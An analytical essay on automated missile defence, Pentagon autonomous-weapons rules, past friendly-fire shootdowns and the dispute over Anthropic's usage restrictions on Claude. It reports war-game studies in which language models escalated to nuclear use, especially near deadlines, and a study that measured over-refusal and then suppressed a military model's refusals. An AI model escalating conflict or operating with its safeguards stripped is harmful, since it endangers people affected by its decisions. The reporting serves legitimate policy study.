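None of these systems needs a general language model. Their core software applies equations of motion and written rules to a few kinds of measurement, and can produce only a few results, such as ignoring, tracking or engaging an object. Engineers can feed it thousands of simulated attacks, vary one measurement at a time and find where its decision changes. They cannot test every situation, and the rules may be wrong for one nobody expected. But engineers can usually trace a bad decision to a particular rule or measurement.

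A language model is a poor fit for this job. It can accept and produce almost any text, so testers can cover only a small part of what it might do. It is also slow by the standards of missile defence. If it takes three seconds to answer, a missile travelling at 800 metres per second has moved 2.4 km, and the radar has to measure its position again. Michael argued, as SecurityWeek reported, that a human operator might be unable to tell by eye what he was shooting at. That is a good argument for the automatic sensors and fire control the military already has, but not for adding a chatbot.

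Machine learning is a more likely addition to the sensors. Engineers can train a small model to sort radar signals or camera images into a few categories, such as warhead, decoy or debris. Because the task is narrow, the model is much easier to test than a language model, although nobody can read its rules as they can with ordinary software. In *Pentagon Says Golden Dome -- "Generational Investment" -- Takes Flight*, Osborn expects AI to help distinguish targets from decoys and recommend which weapon should engage which target. His article is commentary on likely uses and does not confirm any of them.

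General AI systems are entering military work at the planning stage, where people have minutes or days to decide. The Pentagon announced in June 2026 that it would introduce AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting, according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described a network of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with limited supervision) and said that human judgement would stay at the centre of every targeting decision.

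The same report revealed that the military had approved an unannounced change to its targeting doctrine in April. The new text anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, and warns that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official said in response that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

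That assurance is hard to reconcile with Phalanx's automatic mode, unless the official meant only newer AI or only attacks on enemy targets. Protecting a ship from a missile is a much simpler task than picking people or buildings to attack, so experience with Phalanx is weak evidence that a system could do the latter well.

### Authority given in advance

Pre-delegation means authorising a person or machine, before an emergency, to act under stated conditions without asking again. The practice is older than automated weapons. In 1956 President Eisenhower authorised air defence commanders to use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft without asking him first, because bombers might arrive before the commanders could reach him. A captain who activates Auto-Special makes a similar but smaller decision, delegating to a machine instead of a commander.

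In the four missile defence systems, this authority is narrow in several ways:

- **Place.** Phalanx protects one ship and the water close to it. A Patriot battery covers the area that its radar and missiles can reach.
- **Target type.** Criteria such as speed, height and predicted landing point exclude most other objects, though not all of them.
- **Time.** Commanders can turn on automatic operation when they expect an attack and turn it off afterwards. This generally depends on somebody giving the order, so automatic operation may continue longer than it should.
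- **Mode.** The crew can let the machine track and rank targets but keep the decision to fire.

These limits make the machine's authority easier to test and supervise, but they do not make it safe on their own. Both Aegis and Patriot have been involved in fatal mistakes.

A shortage of time is only one reason to settle in advance who has the authority to act. Gopalaswamy and Dant describe drones flying over Langley, an air base in Virginia, on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. The base detected the drones but could not determine their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act. The base needed a decision, from someone with the power to make it, on what it could do about an unidentified drone. Faster software would not have helped much, since the base had more than two weeks.

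An exception for missile defence in an AI contract would use the same method as pre-delegation, but the military would still decide when its own officers and machines may fire.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

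This definition of an autonomous weapon includes operator-supervised systems, which can engage targets by themselves but let a person intervene before they do unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if it finds and ranks them first. By these definitions, Aegis acts as an autonomous weapon in Auto-Special mode and as a semi-autonomous one when a person chooses each target.

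When the Pentagon revised the directive, an official stressed that it sets requirements for autonomous weapons but does not prohibit any particular weapon, Breaking Defense (2023) reported. The directive also does not require a person to approve every shot. Commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to a weapon's use, and a commander may do this by deciding when and where to activate the system.

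This affects OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, because the contract's weapons clause applies only where another rule requires human control. The directive requires human judgement but does not specify control over each shot, so a Pentagon lawyer could reasonably argue that the clause does not cover automatic missile defence.

#### The senior review

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The first approval must come from the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering. The under secretary for acquisition replaces Michael in the second review.

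The officials have to verify, among other things, that:

- the weapon will complete an attack within the time and area that its commander intends, and will otherwise stop or ask an operator;
- its design takes account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets;
- before it enters service, tests have shown how well it performs under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to defeat it;
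- before it enters service, engineers have shown that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour;
- lawyers have reviewed whether it complies with the law.

A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings can require a new review. Using a language model for a function that written rules now perform would probably count as such a change. If the developer then updated its model every few months, the Pentagon would find the process awkward, because each update might change the weapon's behaviour enough to need further tests or approval.

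In cases of urgent military need, the directive also lets any of the reviewing officials ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver covers the review and its checks, but the separate requirements for testing and human judgement still apply.

#### The exemption for defence against fast attacks

Some defensive weapons do not need the senior review. The main exemption covers operator-supervised systems that target equipment for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack leaves very little time to respond, and a saturation attack uses more weapons than people could deal with one by one. The system must be defending an installation with people in it or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft. Separate provisions exempt some defences of uncrewed vehicles and some non-lethal weapons.

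Phalanx on a crewed ship fits this description well. So does Michael's podcast example of a laser that automatically shoots down drones while soldiers sleep on a base, provided somebody is supervising it. The Pentagon must still test an exempt weapon and review its legality, and commanders may not use it outside the exempt category without approval.

The Pentagon governs its own autonomous weapons with a general rule, some written exceptions and a procedure for urgent cases. Michael rejected a similar arrangement with Anthropic. The two differ significantly because the Pentagon can change its own exceptions but would have needed Anthropic's agreement to change those in the contract. Still, the directive shows that a written exception can cover a fast attack without listing every missile or drone that might be used.

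A shield for the whole country is harder to fit into the exemption. The wording allows a networked weapon to be some distance from the installation it protects, but it still refers to "local defense". An interceptor in orbit that destroys a missile headed for a city seems to go beyond that. An autonomous version would probably need the senior review unless the Pentagon changes the directive or grants a waiver.

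#### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and required a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this put the directive on a fixed schedule for the first time. It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the update on time, or at all, so the 2023 version may no longer be in force.

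Senator Ruben Gallego worried that the Pentagon would move too fast. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the order, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", and that the revision could make them more precise.

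CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that the Pentagon should go further and treat the whole chain of software from sensor to weapon as a weapon system in its own right. The directive applies to weapon systems, so it does not cover software that only analyses information or recommends a target. A language model that recommends targets could strongly influence what the military attacks without controlling a weapon, so under the 2023 text it might avoid the directive's tests and reviews.

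### Automation in Golden Dome

When Michael explained why the Pentagon needed AI, he named Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that Trump ordered in January 2025. The order calls for defence against ballistic, hypersonic and advanced cruise missiles, including those of Russia and China. The programme's director, General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, expects it to cost about $185 billion.

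The first stage, due in 2028, will do much less than the order calls for. Guetlein said in September 2026 that it would protect against an attack by a "rogue nation" or one meant to kill US leaders, and would rely largely on equipment the Pentagon already has, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests this could mean the existing interceptors in Alaska, with additions such as Patriot. The full version, which depends on technology that is not yet ready, is due in 2035.

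Guetlein withholds most of the design from the public to avoid helping an adversary. According to MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational*, he said the programme had successfully tested its command and control twice, in December 2025 and the following summer. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Brian Gibson described the first large tests as a check on the software and on the connections between sensors and weapons. Neither article identifies which decisions the software made by itself.

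Guetlein made the clearest public statement about automation in September 2026. Gopalaswamy and Dant quote him as saying that command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more and more automation as the threat accelerates. This resembles a captain changing modes on Aegis, but on a far larger scale. Hundreds of missiles might rise at once, several interceptors might be able to reach each one, and space-based interceptors attacking in the boost phase must hit a missile while its engines are still burning. The software would therefore have to assign interceptors within seconds.

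Gopalaswamy and Dant support the programme and accept that people could not approve each of those shots. But they object that Guetlein did not explain who decides that the threat has accelerated, or which engagements the system may then carry out by itself. They also ask what happens if an enemy learns what triggers the change. They propose writing the rules and practising with them long before anyone needs them. They found no sign in the contracts awarded so far that the government had bought the rules connecting sensors to weapons, although contracts for a secret programme may not show everything.

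The command structure was also unfinished in October 2026. Military planners had produced a concept of operations in February, but ExecutiveGov's *JTF-Gold Adds Cyber Defense Mission for Golden Dome* reported that they still had to settle the roles of the three main operations centres. Until they do, it will be difficult to say who would raise the level of automation during an attack, or who would lower it again.

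Officials have said that AI will have a part in Golden Dome, but they have not said that a language model will. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in command and control. Lyons-Burt (2026) describes a more specific plan in *5 Ways Industry Is Collaborating to Develop Golden Dome*, and writes that the Army wants AI to take over routine work, such as checking that timing data agrees with the satellites, so that the system needs fewer staff. Michael gave no specific task for Claude when he discussed Golden Dome on the podcast.

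A language model could plausibly help people write software for the system, plan exercises or summarise reports for commanders. It would be much less suitable for guiding an interceptor or choosing its target in the last seconds. A harder case is advising a commander on whether to switch from human approval to automatic fire. That decision may take minutes or hours and depend on intelligence reports, which a language model can process. The model would not fire anything itself, but its advice could influence whether hundreds of interceptors became free to fire without human approval. Neither Michael nor Guetlein has publicly proposed this use.

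## What automated defences and language models get wrong

The Aegis and Patriot air defence systems have both shot down aircraft that posed no threat. The official investigations of these mistakes are the best public evidence on how automated defences fail, because they cover real combat and equipment that armed forces had already tested and accepted. There is much less evidence on language models, and most of it comes from simulations.

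### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

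The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the engagement from the ship's data tapes. The crew had the aircraft on their screens for 7 minutes and 5 seconds before the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, knew of it as a possible threat for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds of that time, and was focused on the gunboats for most of those minutes.

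The first mistake involved the radio signals used to identify aircraft. An operator saw a reply in a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s, and he announced an F-14. The reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator had set his equipment to pick up replies from around the airfield, and the setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away unless he moved it by hand. Aegis recorded only the airliner's own code, a type used by civilian aircraft.

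Several of the crew then came to believe that the aircraft was diving towards them. The tapes show it climbing the whole time. When the captain decided to fire, it had passed 12,000 feet at about 380 knots, but crew members remembered 7,800 feet and 445 knots. The petty officer who reported the dive most insistently had a display in front of him that would have shown the aircraft climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist thought that "scenario fulfillment" might explain his reports, meaning that once he was sure an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously made new information fit. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking his own screen.

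Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in its computers. That was not easy, because the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, so he depended on what people told him. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested adding a sign to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

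Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship, had not answered warnings and was low enough to attack. Both men approved of Rogers's decision to fire, given the information he had, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for starting the gunboat battle and letting an airliner fly into it. The Pentagon disciplined nobody. It was judging its own officers, so its description of the errors deserves more trust than its view of who was to blame.

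People controlled every step of this engagement. One officer stood up and told Captain Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. The atmosphere was calmer on the frigate USS Sides, whose captain was watching the same aircraft on his own equipment. He judged that it was no threat to his ship and turned his attention to something else.

An automatic firing rule might not have saved the airliner either. If the captain had activated a rule to engage any unidentified aircraft that came within 10 miles on a closing course and did not respond to warnings, Flight 655 would have met every condition. A rule that spared climbing aircraft with civilian codes would have let it pass, but would also have let through an attacker imitating an airliner. A smaller change, a display that made the true altitude hard to miss, was the most likely to have helped.

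### Patriot in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's software made the identification mistakes and the crews accepted them. Patriot's main job there was to stop ballistic missiles, and it did this well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. None of the nine caused damage or deaths. They were easier targets in some respects because they were fairly slow and, unlike Iraq's Scuds in 1991, did not break up in flight.

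Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft in March and April of that year, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The first was a British Tornado, whose two crew members died, according to The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004). The second was a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, also died. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

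The software's rules were partly to blame for the loss of the Tornado. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. In the second case, the problem seems to have been the operating mode. Scharre writes in *Army of None* that officers ordered the launchers made ready and nobody ordered them to fire, but the battery launched because it was in automatic mode.

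The Defense Science Board blamed three wider problems. The system that identifies friendly aircraft by radio "performed very poorly", as it had in training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Patriot batteries also had weak links to other radars and headquarters, so a crew could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft.

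Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by single aircraft) in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine missiles. The panel described this as a ratio of 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy one. When real attacks are this rare, even very accurate software produces many false alarms. If Patriot's software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been false. At one mistake in 1,000 sorties, it would have raised 41 false alarms, more than four-fifths of all its warnings. These rates are only an illustration, since many flights never came near a Patriot and others passed several.

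The panel recommended giving operators more oversight and control. That was good advice in Iraq, where waiting a little longer would have added little risk on most days and an operator could have asked whether a lone "missile" made sense. But operators would also have needed better information, because a person who has only the computer's label to go on will usually agree with it. If dozens of missiles arrived at once with few friendly aircraft about, insisting on human approval could cause more deaths than it prevented.

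### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen attacked the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea with drones and cruise missiles. The crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg, which was defending the carrier, then mistook two F/A-18s returning to it for more cruise missiles and fired at both, about a minute apart. The two men in the first jet ejected before the missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) reported no major injuries.

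The Navy's investigation describes a ship whose equipment was failing without the watch team knowing. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft had also failed repeatedly. The watch team believed that both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed, so they labelled the jets "unknown" when they appeared.

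Other bad luck contributed. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagement. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. As the missiles flew, somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". The battle watch captain could have ordered a ceasefire but didn't for almost five minutes. A quick order might have stopped the second missile, though probably not the first.

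Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system indicates and stop looking for evidence against it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators found something similar on Gettysburg, where people up and down the chain of command relied too heavily on the ship's technology and failed to voice concerns. They blamed the captain most, calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Task & Purpose), though people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy replaced him in January 2025.

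Training was a large part of the problem. Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the whole group but had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen, and its captain was surprised to learn that some of the strike aircraft had switched to defending the ships.

The software was at fault too. A Navy officer told reporters that the identification problem affected other ships as well as Gettysburg, and another said the service had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in Aegis. Writing before the Navy published its findings, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, claimed in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the Navy had delivered the software in a hurry, with faults it did not tell the crew about. In his account, one operator recognised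 the jet from its radar signals and pressed a button to report it, but the message got stuck in the computer. Eyer relied on unnamed people, so this detail is much less certain than the Navy's admission that the software needed fixing.

Telling sailors to trust their equipment more would have helped the crew of Vincennes, who disregarded good data in 1988, but made things worse for the crew of Gettysburg, who trusted bad data in 2024. Sailors need to know how far to trust their equipment at a given moment. A display showing when the identification system had last worked properly might have helped Gettysburg more than another person with the power to approve the shot, because the captain already had that power and the strike group's commanders could have overruled him.

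These defences should be judged by their successes as well as their mistakes, because a crew that always waited for certainty would have lost ships. By the time of the shootdown, Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships or aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023 without hitting an American warship. In January 2024, CNN reported, the destroyer USS Gravely used Phalanx to destroy a cruise missile that had come within about a mile.

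### Three F-15s over Kuwait

In another case, days into the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters on 2 March 2026, local time, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six aircrew ejected safely and Kuwait acknowledged the mistake, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) from CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East. CENTCOM attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which sounds like a missile battery on the ground.

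A Kuwaiti pilot probably shot down the three US F-15Es. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the incident who believed that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* described reports that a single aircraft had fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. In June, Iranian state television interviewed men who said that their own raid on a US base in Kuwait had caused the confusion (Binnie, 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*), but they had an obvious motive to claim credit.

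If the reports about the fighter are right, a human pilot three times made the same kind of mistake as Patriot's software. Human control of each shot therefore does not prevent all friendly fire. The incident also does not show that a machine would have done better, since the public reports do not explain what the pilot could see or what his controllers had told him.

### What Anthropic's claim rests on

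None of these failures involved a language model. The US District Court for the Northern District of California records that Amodei argued by email that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, citing its training and testing and how serious a mistake could be. But Anthropic had never tested Claude for that use, so the company was reasoning from how the model fails at other work.

That evidence supports the modest claim that nobody has publicly shown Claude to be reliable in such a role. It does not include an error rate, so it cannot show whether Claude would do worse than an exhausted crew. But the lack of demonstrated reliability matters a great deal for a weapon, because the testing requirements in Directive 3000.09 put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system.

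The rarer a system's mistakes have to be, the more testing it needs. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it misidentifies fewer than one friendly aircraft in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without an error. Even at that rate, the system could make four mistakes in a campaign the size of Iraq in 2003.

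For a language model that takes three seconds to answer, 30,000 trials would need about 25 hours of computing. Making the trials realistic is harder. On Gettysburg the trouble came from a helicopter landing, a failing data link and a faulty identification system on the same night. A tester who had not thought of that combination would have learned nothing about it from a perfect score. The tester would also have to repeat much of this work after each update.

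### Experiments with language models

Researchers have mostly tested how language models make decisions in war games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever gave in, even when losing.

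Payne's finding about deadlines is the most relevant to emergencies. GPT-5.2 was generally restrained in games with no fixed end, but became far more aggressive as a known deadline approached. A test without time pressure could therefore give a false impression of how a model would behave during an attack.

Rivera and colleagues found similar tendencies earlier, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They put five models in charge of eight simulated countries, and all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Neither experiment shows that people would have been more careful. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared models with more than 200 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed significantly on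 particular actions.

The models in these experiments were commercial versions with no special military training. They chose moves in a story where nobody could die, and they may have treated it as fiction. A different prompt or list of options could have changed their choices, and Payne's 21 games are a small sample. The results are therefore not a reliable guide to how Claude Gov or any other deployed system would behave. They do give good reason not to let a commercial model decide whether to escalate a war, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about weapons that select and engage targets. The games also did not test identification, which is what failed in the shootdowns.

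Other research supports Michael's worry about unwanted refusals. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on questions written by US Army and special forces veterans. The worst model refused about 98% of the questions. The researchers then altered a military version of one of OpenAI's openly available models to suppress its refusals. The share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its performance on other military tasks fell by about 2% on average.

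This suggests that a military with its own copy of a model could remove many refusals with modest drawbacks. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes models for military users and so benefits from the finding that ordinary models refuse too much. Their highest figure describes one public model and doesn't show how often Claude Gov refused. A model that never refuses could also still give wrong answers, such as identifying an airliner as an F-14.

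Language models might reduce some of the errors that people make. On Vincennes, a language model could have transcribed the crew's spoken reports, and ordinary software could have compared them with the radar data and warned the captain that the "diving" aircraft was climbing. But a misheard report or a false warning would have added another distraction to a room where people were already shouting. Automation bias would also be a risk, perhaps a greater one than with a radar display, because a language model can give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer.

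### The Pentagon's responsibility for testing

The Pentagon's answer to Anthropic is that solving these problems is the department's job. An official told reporters in February 2026 that the department, as the end user, was responsible for keeping within the law, and Directive 3000.09 also makes it responsible for reliability. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

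There is a practical case for the Pentagon's position, because the Pentagon has the radars, the crews and the classified data on enemy missiles. A developer could not have discovered by itself that a weapon would fail when a helicopter landed. But the developer knows how its model was trained and where it has failed for other customers, and the Pentagon's testers would need that information to choose the right trials.

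The Pentagon's record also shows that a known fault can go unfixed. Its exercises had exposed Patriot's identification problem before the invasion of Iraq, but the problem was still unsolved when the war began. Gettysburg's equipment had been failing for weeks before the shootdown, and Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote afterwards that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the strike group. In both cases the military had the authority to test and repair its systems but kept using them.

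## Does a missile attack justify authority over every lawful use?

Pentagon officials have used the threat of a sudden attack to argue that the government needs authority over every lawful use of the AI systems it buys, in peacetime as well as in war. None of them has published the argument step by step, but put together, their statements amount to this:

1. Some attacks leave no time to consult the supplier of an AI system.
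2. During such an attack, no private company should be able to block a lawful defence.
3. Nobody can list all such emergencies in advance.
4. The government therefore needs authority over every lawful use now.

Emil Michael made the points about time and unpredictability. SecurityWeek reported that he described an attack that left 90 seconds to respond and said he could not foresee 20 years of uses. Pete Hegseth made the point about private companies in a post of 27 February, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California reproduced. He wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives", and demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. An official drew the same conclusion, telling Albergotti that "You can't lead tactical ops by exception".

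In its strongest form, the argument is that a cautious government would rather have a contract that allows too much than one that allows too little. The military still has to obey the law under a permissive contract, and commanders can still reject a bad idea. But an overly restrictive contract may make an officer hesitate in the few seconds when he could have stopped a missile, and nobody can correct that afterwards.

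### No time to ask

Some missile attacks leave no time to call the developer, but a ship's crew would need to call only if the contract had left open whether they could use the system to defend against such an attack.

Michael's own version of the exchange fits this. On the All-In podcast episode *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), he recalled Amodei telling him to "just call me if you need another exception", an account that Anthropic disputes. Michael was right that it is irrational to phone a company when the country needs to act at once. But if he remembered the words correctly, "another" suggests that the two men had already discussed some exceptions and that the call was for uses they had not thought of, which would not include the missile attack they had already considered.

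A crew responding to a missile attack has no time to consult the AI's developer, the president, a general or a military lawyer, which is why armed forces delegate authority in advance. This is a good reason to settle the rules beforehand, but it does not help decide whether the Pentagon should write them alone or agree them with a developer.

Michael favours rules of this kind for soldiers. He complained on the podcast that American troops in Afghanistan had needed a legal understanding of every minute on the battlefield. He preferred to give commanders an objective and some red lines, then let them use their judgement. Under that approach, commanders can still decide quickly within limits fixed in advance. He objected to Anthropic's red lines mainly because of who had drawn them.

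An unclear rule does cause delay. Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, complained that a company's terms can change and are "subject to interpretation", in a statement that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic and the DoW*. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's weapons restriction, which was unclear about missile defence. But "any lawful use" needs interpretation too. Lawyers can disagree about whether it is lawful to strike a missile launcher that has not yet fired, and an officer guided only by that phrase would have the same few seconds to decide.

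### Who answers for the decision

Lewin argued mainly from democracy, writing that technology deeply embedded in the military must be under "the exclusive control of our duly elected/appointed leaders". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a similar case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief supporting the government before the appeals court ruled. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but not that it may become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

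Democratic accountability is the best reason to agree that no company should be able to block a lawful defence. Voters can replace a president and Congress can cut off money for an operation, but neither can replace Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), so the company also has to satisfy public shareholders, who have no duty to defend the country. But accountability is weaker for secret decisions, because voters cannot punish a misuse of AI that they never hear about, and the Pentagon uses Claude on classified networks.

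*Frontier AI, Anthropic, and the Limits of Vendor Power in War*, from the pro-Pentagon newsletter amuseonx, compares Anthropic to a manufacturer whose tanks need its approval to start, and which withholds approval because it considers a war illegal. Almost everyone would side with the army there, but Claude Gov would have run without Anthropic's approval. Michael said on the podcast that Anthropic controlled the model in Amazon's government cloud and could change it, but the district court later found otherwise. A closer comparison would be a company that sells tanks on the written condition that the army does not use them against protesters at home. The army could still physically drive the tanks anywhere, and it could refuse to sign if it objected to the condition.

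Even Anthropic's critics generally accept that a company may refuse to sell. Michael said a company that does not want the Department of War to use its product for the department's work should not sell to it. Dean Ball, a former member of the Trump administration, called Lewin's principle "entirely defensible" but thought the Pentagon should enforce it by cancelling Anthropic's contract and publicly explaining why.

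The disagreement is about the conditions a company may attach when it sells. The Pentagon was already using Claude under both restrictions when it asked Anthropic to remove them. In *Anthropic and the Department of War*, thezvi (2026) argues that this is quite different from refusing to accept such terms in a new contract. The Pentagon's best reply is that it had since come to depend on Claude. When only one company's model is available on classified networks, that company's conditions restrict the military much more than an ordinary supplier's would.

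Chamath Palihapitiya, one of the podcast's hosts, raised a similar worry about a state health programme whose AI supplier disagrees with the state's abortion law. He concluded that governments and businesses should not depend on a single model. A second supplier would reduce that dependence without giving the government authority over everything the original supplier makes.

### What the developer knows

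Anthropic did not claim to represent voters. It claimed to know how its models fail.

At the hearing in May 2026, two of the appeals court judges suggested that Claude's unpredictability, together with the government's lack of trust in Anthropic, could justify treating the company as a risk. Judge Gregory Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But unpredictability is at least as good a reason to keep a model away from weapons until somebody has tested it, whoever makes that decision.

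Expert knowledge gives a developer good reason to warn officials, who should listen, but it gives less support to a veto. An engineer may know that a bridge is likely to collapse, but this does not entitle him to decide whether an army should risk crossing it. Officials can easily ignore a warning, though, as the Pentagon showed when it went to war without solving Patriot's identification problem. A usage restriction is harder to ignore because they have to renegotiate it or knowingly break the contract.

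Forcing a developer to drop such a restriction would also override the developer's warning. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Nolan that this would set "a very dangerous precedent" if the company itself considered the technology unreliable for life-and-death use (*The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*, 2026).

The developer's knowledge matters more for the restriction on autonomous weapons than for the one on surveillance. The main question about autonomous weapons is whether the model works, and good tests could eventually answer it. The objection to surveillance is also partly technical. The district court recorded Anthropic's worry that Claude might end up collecting "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". But Amodei would still have objected to a model that collected exactly what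 the user intended, and knowing how a model works does not make anyone an authority on how much privacy Americans should have.

### Conscience and the power to refuse

Anthropic also argued that dropping the two limits would "contradict our deeply held values". The people who work for a company can have a conscience, even if it is debatable whether the company itself can. Nolan reported that more than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Catholic theologians and ethicists filed a brief supporting the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

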